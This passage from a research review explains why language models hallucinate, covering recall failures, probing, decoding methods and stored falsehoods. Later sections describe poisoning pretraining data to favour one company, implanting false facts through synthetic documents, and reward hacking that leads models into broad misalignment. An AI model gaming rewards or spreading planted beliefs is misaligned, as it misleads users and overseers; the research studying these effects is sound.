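The high encoding rates also depend on the use of Wikipedia as the source. Developers are likely to include it in training data, and other websites repeat much of its content. Calderon and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to other sources. WikiProfile contains few if any one-off facts like Adam Kalai's birthday, which the theory of guessing predicts models won't know.

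Another objection is that a model needs to pass only one of two tests to have encoded a fact, but all four to know it, which makes recall failures more common. Calderon and colleagues reply that knowledge should not depend on how someone asks. They compared the article's wording with everyday wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in any. But these tests compared overall success rates, which can stay the same even if individual answers switch between right and wrong.

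The direction of the question matters more. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, but it passed the two direct ones for 83%. Counting only direct questions would halve its recall failures, so the strict rule exaggerates the problem. Recall would still be the more common cause of failure, accounting for about 16% of all facts, compared with 5% that the model had not encoded.

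### Why thinking helps

Thinking helps a model answer questions such as where a band first played, which is surprising because they don't need several steps of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one is right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model find a fact it has stored.

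If thinking helped only by making answers more varied, it would produce more occasional right answers, but not more consistent ones. In models trained to think, thinking made right answers more consistent. In the Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, it produced more occasional right answers and fewer consistent ones, as greater variety would. Thinking also recovered at most about 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded, compared with 40% to 65% for encoded facts. This suggests that thinking helps models recall facts rather than infer them, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

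Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, provide stronger evidence. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original thinking. This raised accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler questions about people, companies and books. The filler contains no information about the answers, so the extra right answers must have come from the weights. Repeating the sentence worked better than writing it once, which suggests that the model used the additional tokens for computation. On the SimpleQA questions, adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

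Filler never helped as much as real thinking, because the content matters too. When the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, it gave Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model the facts from this list, except the statement that gave the answer, and it again answered correctly. With filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Recalling related facts seems to make the missing one easier to recall, much as a person may remember a name by going through the names around it.

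This also creates a new source of error, because the model may invent the related facts. On the SimpleQA questions, 41% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the thinking was true, but only 26% were right when at least one was false. Hard questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, which explains part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

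Current models may not make full use of thinking when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models do not reason as well as they can on recall questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to recall more.

### Errors with and without knowledge

In their work on slightly changed prompts, Simhi and colleagues judge what a model knows from its own answers instead of a source text. They use the label HK− for errors on questions that the model missed in all six attempts, and HK+ for errors that a changed prompt caused on questions it had always answered correctly. (H stands for hallucination and K for knowledge.)

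In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues tested this distinction with steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it answers. They took the average difference between the model's activity on right answers and on wrong ones, and added it to 48 attention heads while the model answered new questions. Steering supplies no facts about the question, so it should help only when the weights already hold the answer. On trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. The higher rate for HK+ errors supports the classification, but the HK− corrections suggest that the models held some of the answers they had missed six times.

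*HACK* also divides errors by how certain the model was, which gives four categories.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Error despite knowledge (HK+) | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Error without knowledge (HK−) | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Between 9% and 43% of HK+ errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The label "uninformed guess" is misleading because a model that had learned a falsehood from its training text would also fail all six attempts with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that this category may include memorized errors, which their method cannot separate from guesses.

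### Answers a model can rank but not give

Six attempts are few, and even a thousand may not be enough. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. The researchers then measured knowledge by ranking the answers instead of looking at the one the model gave:

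*knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer*

The result depends on how one scores the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on other questions to judge from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. If the internal score ranks answers better than every external one, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

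One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put the right answer higher in three pairs, and asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five. The probe did so in all eight, and it ranked "Volvo Buses" first although the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 samples.

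The probe scored 40% higher than the best external measure on average across all questions and models. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, so hidden knowledge varies greatly between models. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. With the right answer added to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those where every sample was wrong.

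Ranking a right answer first is a weaker ability than producing it, and a probe might be detecting something other than the fact. A preference for answers the model is likely to write can't explain the result, because the model had never written these right answers. The test also compares many answers to the same question, which is harder than judging one statement at a time. But it used only one wording per question and four kinds of fact, and nobody has shown that the gap is as large in frontier models.

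### How many errors come from missing knowledge?

The published figures from these experiments imply very different shares of missing knowledge.

| Source | Models | Evidence that the model holds the fact | Errors left over as missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Gemma 3 12B | It completes the passage | 13%, 25%, 52% |
| Sok and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | At least one of 16 attempts with reasoning is right | 41%, 53% |
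| Gekhman and colleagues, *Inside-Out* | Three models of 7 to 9 billion weights | The probe ranks the right answer first | About 86% |
| Simhi and colleagues, *HACK* | Three models of 7 to 9 billion weights | Six out of six attempts are right | 90% to 96% |

Model size explains some but not all of the difference. A frontier model has learned more, but Gemma 3 12B has a far lower share than the models in the last two rows and is not much larger. Llama 3.1 70B also has a higher share than the 8B version. The larger Llama makes fewer errors, and those that remain may concern harder facts.

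The evidence each method accepts matters more. A hundred-word passage gives a model a lot of help recalling a fact, whereas six short attempts without thinking give it little chance to show what it holds. In *Inside-Out*, the share would fall from 86% to about 60% if a fact counted as held either when the probe ranks the answer first or when at least one of the 1,000 samples is right, though some of those right answers would be lucky. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is more lenient still, and counts a fact as retained if any of the model's five most likely tokens shares three consecutive characters with the answer.

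The methods also count different things as errors. WikiProfile counts a fact as unknown if the model misses any one of four questions. This adds many recall failures to the total, which makes the share of missing knowledge look smaller. *HACK* counts an error as made despite knowledge only when a change of prompt spoils an otherwise reliable answer. A fact that the model could reach only by thinking therefore counts as missing, which makes the share of missing knowledge look larger.

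## How does a wrong answer win at the moment of output?

Models sometimes give a wrong answer even though they hold the right one, so part of the explanation must lie in the steps between reading the question and writing the answer. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find the faulty step. They started from the account in which early feed-forward layers add information about the subject and later attention heads extract the attribute the question asks for. For each error, they asked which of these two steps had failed.

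### Two places where recall breaks

The researchers gave Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-J, each with 6 to 7 billion weights, sentences to complete, such as "The capital city of France is". For each error, they applied the logit lens, which converts vectors from partway through the model into vocabulary scores, to every feed-forward layer's output at the subject's last token. They then recorded the right answer's best rank across the layers. If the answer never entered the top 1% of the vocabulary, they classed the error as an enrichment failure. If it did, they classed the error as an extraction failure, because the model had brought up the answer but not selected it. Extraction failures made up 78% of Llama 2's errors, 70% of Pythia's and 33% of GPT-J's.

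Enrichment failures tended to involve obscure subjects and sometimes produced nonsense. One model completed "Mountain City Four was formed in" with "December", when the answer should have been a place. In extraction failures, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of association with a prompt about Elon Ganor, a little-known technology figure. "Elon" and "tech" were associated with "Musk" strongly enough to override the right answer.

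The two kinds of error also responded differently to noise. When Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's input vectors, the models came to rank the right answer above the wrong one in 55% of attempts for extraction failures, but in only 14% for enrichment failures. The researchers also swapped parts of the calculation between runs, which linked enrichment failures mainly to early feed-forward layers and extraction failures to upper attention heads.

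However, the 1% threshold is generous. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so an answer could rank 320th and still pass. The model may also still know a fact after an enrichment failure, which shows only that this particular sentence did not elicit it.

### The right token and its strongest rival

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in a different paper that is also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, look at the last step, where the model turns its final vector into logits. They define a selection margin for the first token of the answer:

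*selection margin = logit of the right token − logit of its strongest rival*

Suppose the right token has a logit of 14 and a wrong one has 15.5. The margin is −1.5, so the wrong token is about 4.5 times as probable, and greedy decoding picks it. Every error at the first token has a negative or zero margin, so the margin alone does not explain the error. The researchers wanted to know whether the right token was detectable earlier in the calculation, and what would make it win.

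The researchers tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on 500 questions each from PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works. Each model got the first token wrong on 358 to 426 of them. The researchers compared the right token with up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type, and called it readable if it scored higher than the decoys in the middle layers.

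The right token was readable with the logit lens in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model, and with a trained probe in 27% to 31%. An identical probe trained on random labels found it in 10% to 15%, about the rate expected by chance with eight decoys. Some information about the right answer is therefore present in a minority of failures, but it may be less than the full fact. A model that has learned only that someone is French could rank Lyon above eight cities in other countries. The readable failures also differed by method. Only 10% to 16% of failures were readable with all three of the logit lens, the probe, and a corrected version of the logit lens.

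Each token has a direction in the model's last matrix, and its logit depends on how far the final vector extends in that direction. Ruscio and Thompson call this the token's support. They then edited the final vector to set the right token's support to the median level found in the model's correct answers. This made the right first token win in 83% to 92% of failures, whereas a random change of the same size did so in less than 1%. Adjusting only the strongest rival's support to its typical level in correct answers did so in 3% to 8%.

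Even with the right first token, the full answer was correct in only 30% to 38% of the failures. The edit isn't a remedy, because applying it requires knowing the right answer. Its success also doesn't show that the model knew the answer, since enough extra support could make the model output almost any token. Readable failures were no easier to correct than the others. When the researchers paired readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, the edit worked less often on the readable ones in all eight models.

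They also tested whether a habit of favoring common words causes the errors. The average final vector, which reflects the model's general leaning across all the questions, favored the wrong token over the right one in 67% to 82% of failures. This leaning was related to how common the tokens are in ordinary text. But removing the word-frequency direction corrected at most 5% of failures, so a preference for common words explains few of the errors by itself.

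The best evidence of recall failure came from questions that a model answered correctly in one format but incorrectly in another, for example with "Q:" in place of "Question:". The researchers found 18 to 45 such pairs per model. They copied the residual stream from the successful run into the failing one, three-quarters of the way through the model. This restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when they copied it from a different question. The copied activity must have contained something specific to the fact that was lost in the failing run because of a trivial change in format.

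Copying only the late feed-forward outputs also worked in at least half the cases. In just two models, copying only the late attention outputs worked clearly better than copying them from another question. These results cast doubt on the earlier account of extraction failures, which would suggest that selection fails only in late attention. But these pairs came from at most 9% of the questions, so they can't show how common such failures are.

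### Commitment failure

The selection margin compares single tokens, but an answer may have several accepted names that begin with different tokens. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, add up the probabilities of these first tokens. In one example, where the right answer is St Basil's Cathedral, "Saint" has a probability of 0.244, "C" has 0.131 and "St" has 0.115, and other accepted beginnings bring the total to 0.501. "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", has 0.312. Greedy decoding picks "Mos" because it is the most probable single token, even though the accepted beginnings are more probable together.

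Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the accepted first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2 but the final answer was wrong. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 short questions each. Commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest models (about a billion weights), 41% in a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, and 47% in a Llama model with 70 billion. Larger models made fewer errors overall but more commitment failures, with the count rising from 401 to 780 across the Llama models. They conclude that larger models more often give a wrong answer despite having learned the correct one.

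That conclusion depends on whether probability on the first token is a sign of knowledge. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model wrote an accepted first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. Many people are called Adam, so a high probability for "Adam" may come from Levine rather than Smith.

Some of these cases may not be errors. The researchers checked each answer's text against a list of accepted names, so a correct answer in an unlisted form would begin with the right token and still count as wrong. In the largest instruction-tuned models, about four-fifths of the answers that went wrong after the first token also had an acceptable second token. The results for full-sentence answers are also unclear, because the main text reports that the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 at the decisive point in wrong answers,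 while an appendix reports almost none.

The remaining 20% are the strict cases, in which the model's first token was wrong even though the accepted first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. They made up 3% of errors in the smallest models and 10% in the largest Llama model. These are real near misses, but guessing can also produce them. If a model narrows a question down to four candidates and gives each about 25%, the right answer will pass the 0.2 threshold whenever it is among them. Larger models are probably better at narrowing down the candidates, so the rate of strict cases could rise with size even if the models had not learned the particular facts.

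Split spellings don't explain the strict cases in the larger models, either. In the largest instruction-tuned models, a single spelling typically had about 99% of the right answer's probability, but one wrong token was more probable than that spelling. Adding up the probabilities of the right answer's spellings before choosing corrected about 2% of the strict cases in these models, or roughly four of the 170 in Llama 70B. It corrected 6% to 7% in the base versions, where the probability was more spread out.

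### Instruction tuning makes errors more confident

Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend with size to instruction tuning. In the strict cases, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In the base models, it stayed near 0.30 at every size.

This contrast concerns how confident the errors are. Commitment failures became more common with size in the Llama base models too, rising from 18% of errors to 40%. The largest Qwen model had almost the same rate before and after tuning, 42% and 41%. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make these failures look more certain, but it doesn't explain why they are more common in larger models.

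In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on very confident errors. They compared base and tuned versions of five models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on about 22,000 questions. An error counted as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base versions. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768.

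Part of the increase came from the chat format, which only the tuned models received. When both versions of three models received the same plain prompt, the tuned versions still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

These errors were rarely near misses. In Mistral-7B, the right token ranked first in only about 4% of them, and those answers went wrong later. It ranked below 50th in over a third. The gap between the top two tokens stayed close to zero through the first 85% of the layers, then grew to more than 4 logits, making the top token over 50 times as probable as the next. Confident correct answers showed the same pattern, so the late growth in the gap does not distinguish a true answer from a false one.

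Huang and colleagues attribute confident errors to preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favor the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization, always rewards a wider gap between the two, even when the model has no knowledge to support either. Huang and colleagues limited the gap. After eight passes through the training data, their version made 35% fewer confident errors than the standard method, but after one pass it made only 2% fewer. So the limit mainly prevents damage from prolonged training and has little effect on the confident errors that are already there.

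### Lower temperature

Changes to decoding are attractive because they don't require changing the model's weights. The simplest is to lower the temperature, which makes the model choose less randomly but doesn't change the order of the tokens. If a wrong token ranks first, a lower temperature makes the error more likely. In the St Basil's example, sampling at a temperature of 1 would begin with an accepted name about half the time, while greedy decoding never would. Randomness helps with such questions but causes errors on others where the right token ranks first.

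In recent models, these effects roughly cancel out. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions in four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B. The share of questions with complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point in every model.

Temperature also matters little when a model answers from documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of these combinations. With about 32,000 tokens of text, scores at the best and worst temperatures typically differed by 2 points, although the gap reached nearly 9 points for a small Llama model. The best and worst models differed by more than 70 points.

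In older models, higher temperatures produced more invented items in lists, so a low temperature may still help with long answers. It removes errors caused by randomly sampling a less likely token, but not errors where the most likely token is wrong.

### Contrasting layers

A second approach tries to change which token ranks first. DoLa, which Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues introduced, relies on the idea that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. It compares each token's probability at the final layer with its probability at an earlier one, and favors tokens that have gained the most:

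*score = log(probability at the final layer ÷ probability at the earlier layer)*

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. An earlier layer gives Sydney 40% and Canberra 3%, and the final layer gives them 50% and 30%. Ordinary greedy decoding picks Sydney. DoLa picks Canberra because its probability grew tenfold between the two layers, while Sydney's grew by a factor of only 1.25. For each token it generates, DoLa uses whichever earlier layer's predictions differ most from the final layer's. It considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, which keeps out absurd tokens whose probability grew from almost nothing.

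*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across six older models with 7 to 65 billion weights, DoLa raised accuracy on questions with a single right option by 2 to 9 points, but the models still got only 31% to 37% of them right. Changing DoLa to choose the earlier layer by its attention patterns helped mainly on questions with several right options.

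DoLa did less well when models had to write the answers. Yu and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With DoLa, their three models correctly answered 17% to 27% of rephrased questions they had originally missed, but got 28% to 34% of the questions they had originally answered correctly wrong. Putting five example questions and answers in the prompt corrected about as many errors and turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that errors on Natural Questions often come from too little knowledge of the subject, which DoLa can't supply by contrasting layers.

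DoLa is also weak against confident errors. Huang and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B with settings that kept at least 97% of the right answers, and it removed only 8% of the confident errors (27 out of 324). DoLa's rule for excluding very unlikely tokens helps to explain this. If the cut-off is a tenth of the top token's probability, no other token can qualify when the top token has more than 91%, so DoLa has to choose the same token as greedy decoding.

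### Steering toward truth

Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention in 2023. The method finds attention heads whose activity differs between true and false statements, then shifts that activity in the direction associated with truth as the model writes. It requires a set of examples labeled true or false but, unlike Ruscio and Thompson's edit, doesn't require knowing the answer to the current question.

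The steering test in *HACK* used a similar method. Steering corrected at most about one in five errors on facts that the models could otherwise give reliably, and it helped even less with questions they had always missed.

### When one error leads to another

Each token a model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so an early mistake can cause later ones. In 2023, Muru Zhang and colleagues called this snowballing. They described models that gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims, many of which the same models identified as false when asked about them separately. A model makes such claims because they fit what it has already written, not because it has stored them as facts.

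The same dependence appears within a single name. Huang and colleagues argue that once a model has written a wrong first token, the rest of the name follows almost automatically. Yeom and colleagues measured this and found that in the largest instruction-tuned models, when the first two tokens of a wrong answer matched an accepted name, the second token was almost certain once the model had written the first.

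Correcting the first token is not enough to ensure a correct answer. In Ruscio and Thompson's experiment, the edit usually put the right first token in place, but most answers stayed wrong. If a model hasn't learned the rest of the name, the tokens after the first can also be wrong.

Thinking before answering lets a model consider several candidates before committing to one. But errors made while thinking can also lead to more errors, since the models that invented facts while thinking were more often wrong in the end. Asking a model to reconsider a finished answer works poorly. In Huang and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B, it removed 5% of the confident errors but also lost 19% of the right answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lost 98% of the right answers.

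Another option is to compare several answers that the model generates from scratch, so that a mistake in one can't affect the next. This can catch guesses that vary, but Huang and colleagues found that when they sampled ten more answers, 68% of confident errors in tuned models came back with the same false name. Taking a vote among ten reasoned answers removed only 7% of Llama 3 8B's confident errors.

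## When is the falsehood itself stored?

A model that repeatedly gives the same false name may have learned the falsehood in training, but repetition alone can't show this. The case for storage depends on whether models repeat false claims from their training text and use them as they use true facts.

### Misconceptions and outdated facts

Models learn from text written by people, which contains many false claims. In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that measures how often models repeat them. *DISCO* (2025), which uses the questions to test a way of steering models, gives the example of asking which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. Models often answer Gillette, probably because of advertising slogans in their training data.

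The razor question also shows why a wrong answer on TruthfulQA doesn't prove that the model has stored a false claim. The question repeats most of Gillette's slogan, so a model that has learned only which company goes with those words will name Gillette. The same model might not rank Gillette first when asked to compare razors. TruthfulQA scores only the answer to its own question and doesn't test whether the model applies the claim elsewhere.

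Outdated facts are a clearer case. Slocum and colleagues picked newsworthy events from after Llama 3.3 70B's training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and wrote false versions in which the events had not happened. Before any training on these versions, the model declined to answer about half the time, on the grounds that the event came after its training data. When it did answer, its answers already tended to match the false versions.

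An outdated answer should pass every test for a stored falsehood, because the model learned it as a fact when it was still true. Filtering false text out of the training data would not prevent such errors. Some TruthfulQA questions also became outdated, and according to *DISCO* the benchmark's creators have since removed them.

### How much false text does it take?

Researchers can also add false statements to a model's training data and measure how much its answers change. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights further on passages about 52 well-established facts. They varied the share of passages that gave a false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

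When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. Answers that matched neither option stayed at roughly 25% to 35% throughout, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones rather than the models becoming less definite. A model's preference typically stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then flipped suddenly.

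These doses are extreme because the extra training contained only the chosen facts, whereas any one falsehood is a tiny part of the text in ordinary pretraining. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary pretraining in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained small models from scratch and mixed in a little text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Without this text, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favored company in 52.5% of new comparisons. That rose to 64% when the added text made up one in 100,000 training tokens, and to 71.5% when it made up one in 1,000.

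Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, the tuned version of the same model preferred the favored company 54% of the time, compared with 51% for a tuned model that had never seen the added text. In the smallest model, about 40% of the shift remained. The test measured preferences between brands, which may be easier to remove than facts, and it cannot show whether tuning erased the preference or only suppressed it.

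Neither experiment shows whether a model acts on a falsehood it has learned. To test this, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matching copies on the true capitals (*Misinformation Without Triggers*). When completing sentences about a capital, the models trained on false statements ranked the false city above the true one 96% to 100% of the time.

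The researchers next used the models' knowledge in a game. A board shows eight cities, one of which is the capital of France. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers. The table gives results for four of the models.

| Model | False capital preferred in sentences | Game picks the false capital: true training → false training | Game picks the true capital: true training → false training |
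|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

Llama picked the false capital in fewer than 3% of games. If it had replaced Paris with Berlin in everything it had stored about France, it would have picked Berlin almost every time. The models had learned to complete a sentence falsely, but in the game they mostly kept using the true fact.

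The game does understate the effect, because the rule can tolerate one wrong answer. On a single question that separated the two cities, the smallest Qwen model leaned toward the false one 42% of the time after false training, compared with 27% to 29% after true training. False training also caused errors with no obvious link to the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, but the false city accounted for only 10 of them. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule may pick a third city.

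According to the predictions in the first section, replacing a single stored association should correct a stored falsehood. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu retrained models on the true capitals until they preferred the true city in at least 96% of direct comparisons. In the game, the models still picked the right city only 11% of the time, no better than chance. Models that had never seen the false capitals scored 88% after the same retraining. But this experiment had swapped capitals among a whole group of countries. In another experiment, which added false statements alongside the true ones, accuracy after retraining was 83%.

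### Facts implanted on purpose

The false capitals appeared in short, repetitive statements. A falsehood is stored more deeply when the training text presents it as part of the world. Synthetic document fine-tuning is based on this idea. One language model writes articles, textbook passages and papers that take a false fact for granted, and another model trains on them. Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false facts. For each one, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

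The model used most of the implanted facts in tasks and in estimates several steps removed from them. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. When the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, its agreement with the implanted facts fell only slightly. In debates with another model, it usually defended the falsehood. Longer reasoning made little difference to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

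A model given the same false facts only in its prompt also used them in tasks, but often dropped them when challenged. Keeping a false fact when challenged is therefore a better sign that the model has stored it than using it in further inferences.

The least plausible facts were fragile even after training. The model applied the inverse cube law when solving physics problems, but when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. A probe of internal activity, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most of the implanted facts as true. But in Llama 3.1 8B, a stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most of the falsehoods. It missed all the invented events dated after the training data ended and three of the five invented earlier events. This probe may have relied on the style of the synthetic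 documents, so the fact that it detected a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured disbelief differently, by translating the activity in a model's middle layers into vocabulary and counting words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". In the original Qwen3 8B, these words appeared much more often when the text contained a false fact. In a copy trained on documents about one false fact, they appeared no more often for that fact than for true ones, but still appeared for other false facts.

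A model can reason from a falsehood it has not stored and show no internal sign of disbelief, which limits what this kind of evidence can prove. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in a marked place in the prompt. They then put new false facts, which the weights did not contain, in that place. With 10,000 training facts, the model answered simple questions in line with the new fact, without mentioning the prompt, 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. Words for falsity were again rare. However, when a user pushed back, this model gave way more easily than the models trained on a single fact.

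Training on a single fact also made the models worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, so they may have accepted the implanted fact partly because of this broader decline.

Some implanted beliefs are shallow. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a training task to score well without doing the intended task. Learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave more broadly. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the models then spoke well of it. But the models still became broadly misaligned when they later learned to reward hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents predictably add new associations but cannot easily override existing ones.

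*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a more general doubt about whether a model trained on such documents believes the implanted fact. The model may be playing a role in which the fact is true, or may hold the fact only in some contexts. Telling whether it believes an implanted fact is about as hard as telling whether it believes anything else.

Even so, implanted facts are the strongest evidence that weights can store a falsehood in the full sense. When the implanted fact is plausible, the model keeps asserting it across different questions, reasons from it, and maintains it when challenged. Implanted facts are weaker evidence about ordinary hallucinations, because few natural falsehoods appear in 40,000 documents that all agree, and a popular myth usually appears alongside corrections.

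### When a common association outweighs the truth

Training text can also lead a model to a falsehood that the text never stated. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) explain many hallucinations this way. A model can't memorize a separate continuation for every possible prompt, so it relies on fragments of the prompt that often preceded particular words in its training text. The researchers call these fragments subsequences because their tokens stay in order but need not be adjacent.

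For a fragment and a phrase in the answer, they define:

*association = log(probability of the phrase when the prompt contains the fragment ÷ probability of the phrase overall)*

If the fragments act independently, their associations add up, and the model favors the answer with the larger total. For example, a prompt might describe a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". The right answer is Elvis Crespo, but models may write Elton John, who was born in England. Suppose both names are equally likely overall. "Successful singer" followed by "El" makes Elton John 40 times as likely and Crespo twice as likely, while "born in New York" makes only Crespo more likely, by a factor of 10. Crespo's combined factor is then 20, so the model still favors Elton John. In an open model called OLMo, adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" raised the probability of Elton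 John further. The sentence is not evidence for him, but its words are associated with him because he wrote songs for that film.

Frequent associations have an advantage during training. In a simplified model of the process, Sun and colleagues show that each association changes the weights in proportion to how often its fragment appears and how far the model's predictions are from the data. Rare fragments have little effect even when the predictions are badly wrong.

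To find the fragment behind a hallucination, the researchers produce 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, and see which still lead to the false phrase. They then build up the fragment one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each step. To test the fragment, they keep it, fill the rest of the prompt with other text, and count how often the same hallucination returns.

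When researchers kept half of each prompt, the falsehood returned 46.5% of the time in a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 42.5% of the time in OLMo. Fragments chosen by the best standard method brought it back only 20% and 27.5% of the time, respectively. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarize a paper from its web link and wrongly named "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous paper from 2014. It named the same paper when given pieces of the link surrounded by random tokens.

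OLMo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could look for the source of these associations. They measured what share of the documents containing a fragment also contained the hallucinated phrase. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the fragment reproduced the hallucination.

The correlation links the errors to the training text, but not to false claims in it. A document that mentions both *The Lion King* and Elton John is probably accurate. These errors therefore fail the first prediction for a stored falsehood, that the training text makes the false claim. The account also covers guesses. If neither the right answer nor the wrong one is strongly associated with anything in the prompt, small differences and random sampling decide between them. So we can't tell from this account how many hallucinations come from a strong false association.

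### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) put 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much this changed the model's output probabilities. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as an associated hallucination, meaning that it depended on something the model had learned about the person. They counted the rest as unassociated.

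| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Associated share of errors | 16% | 14% |

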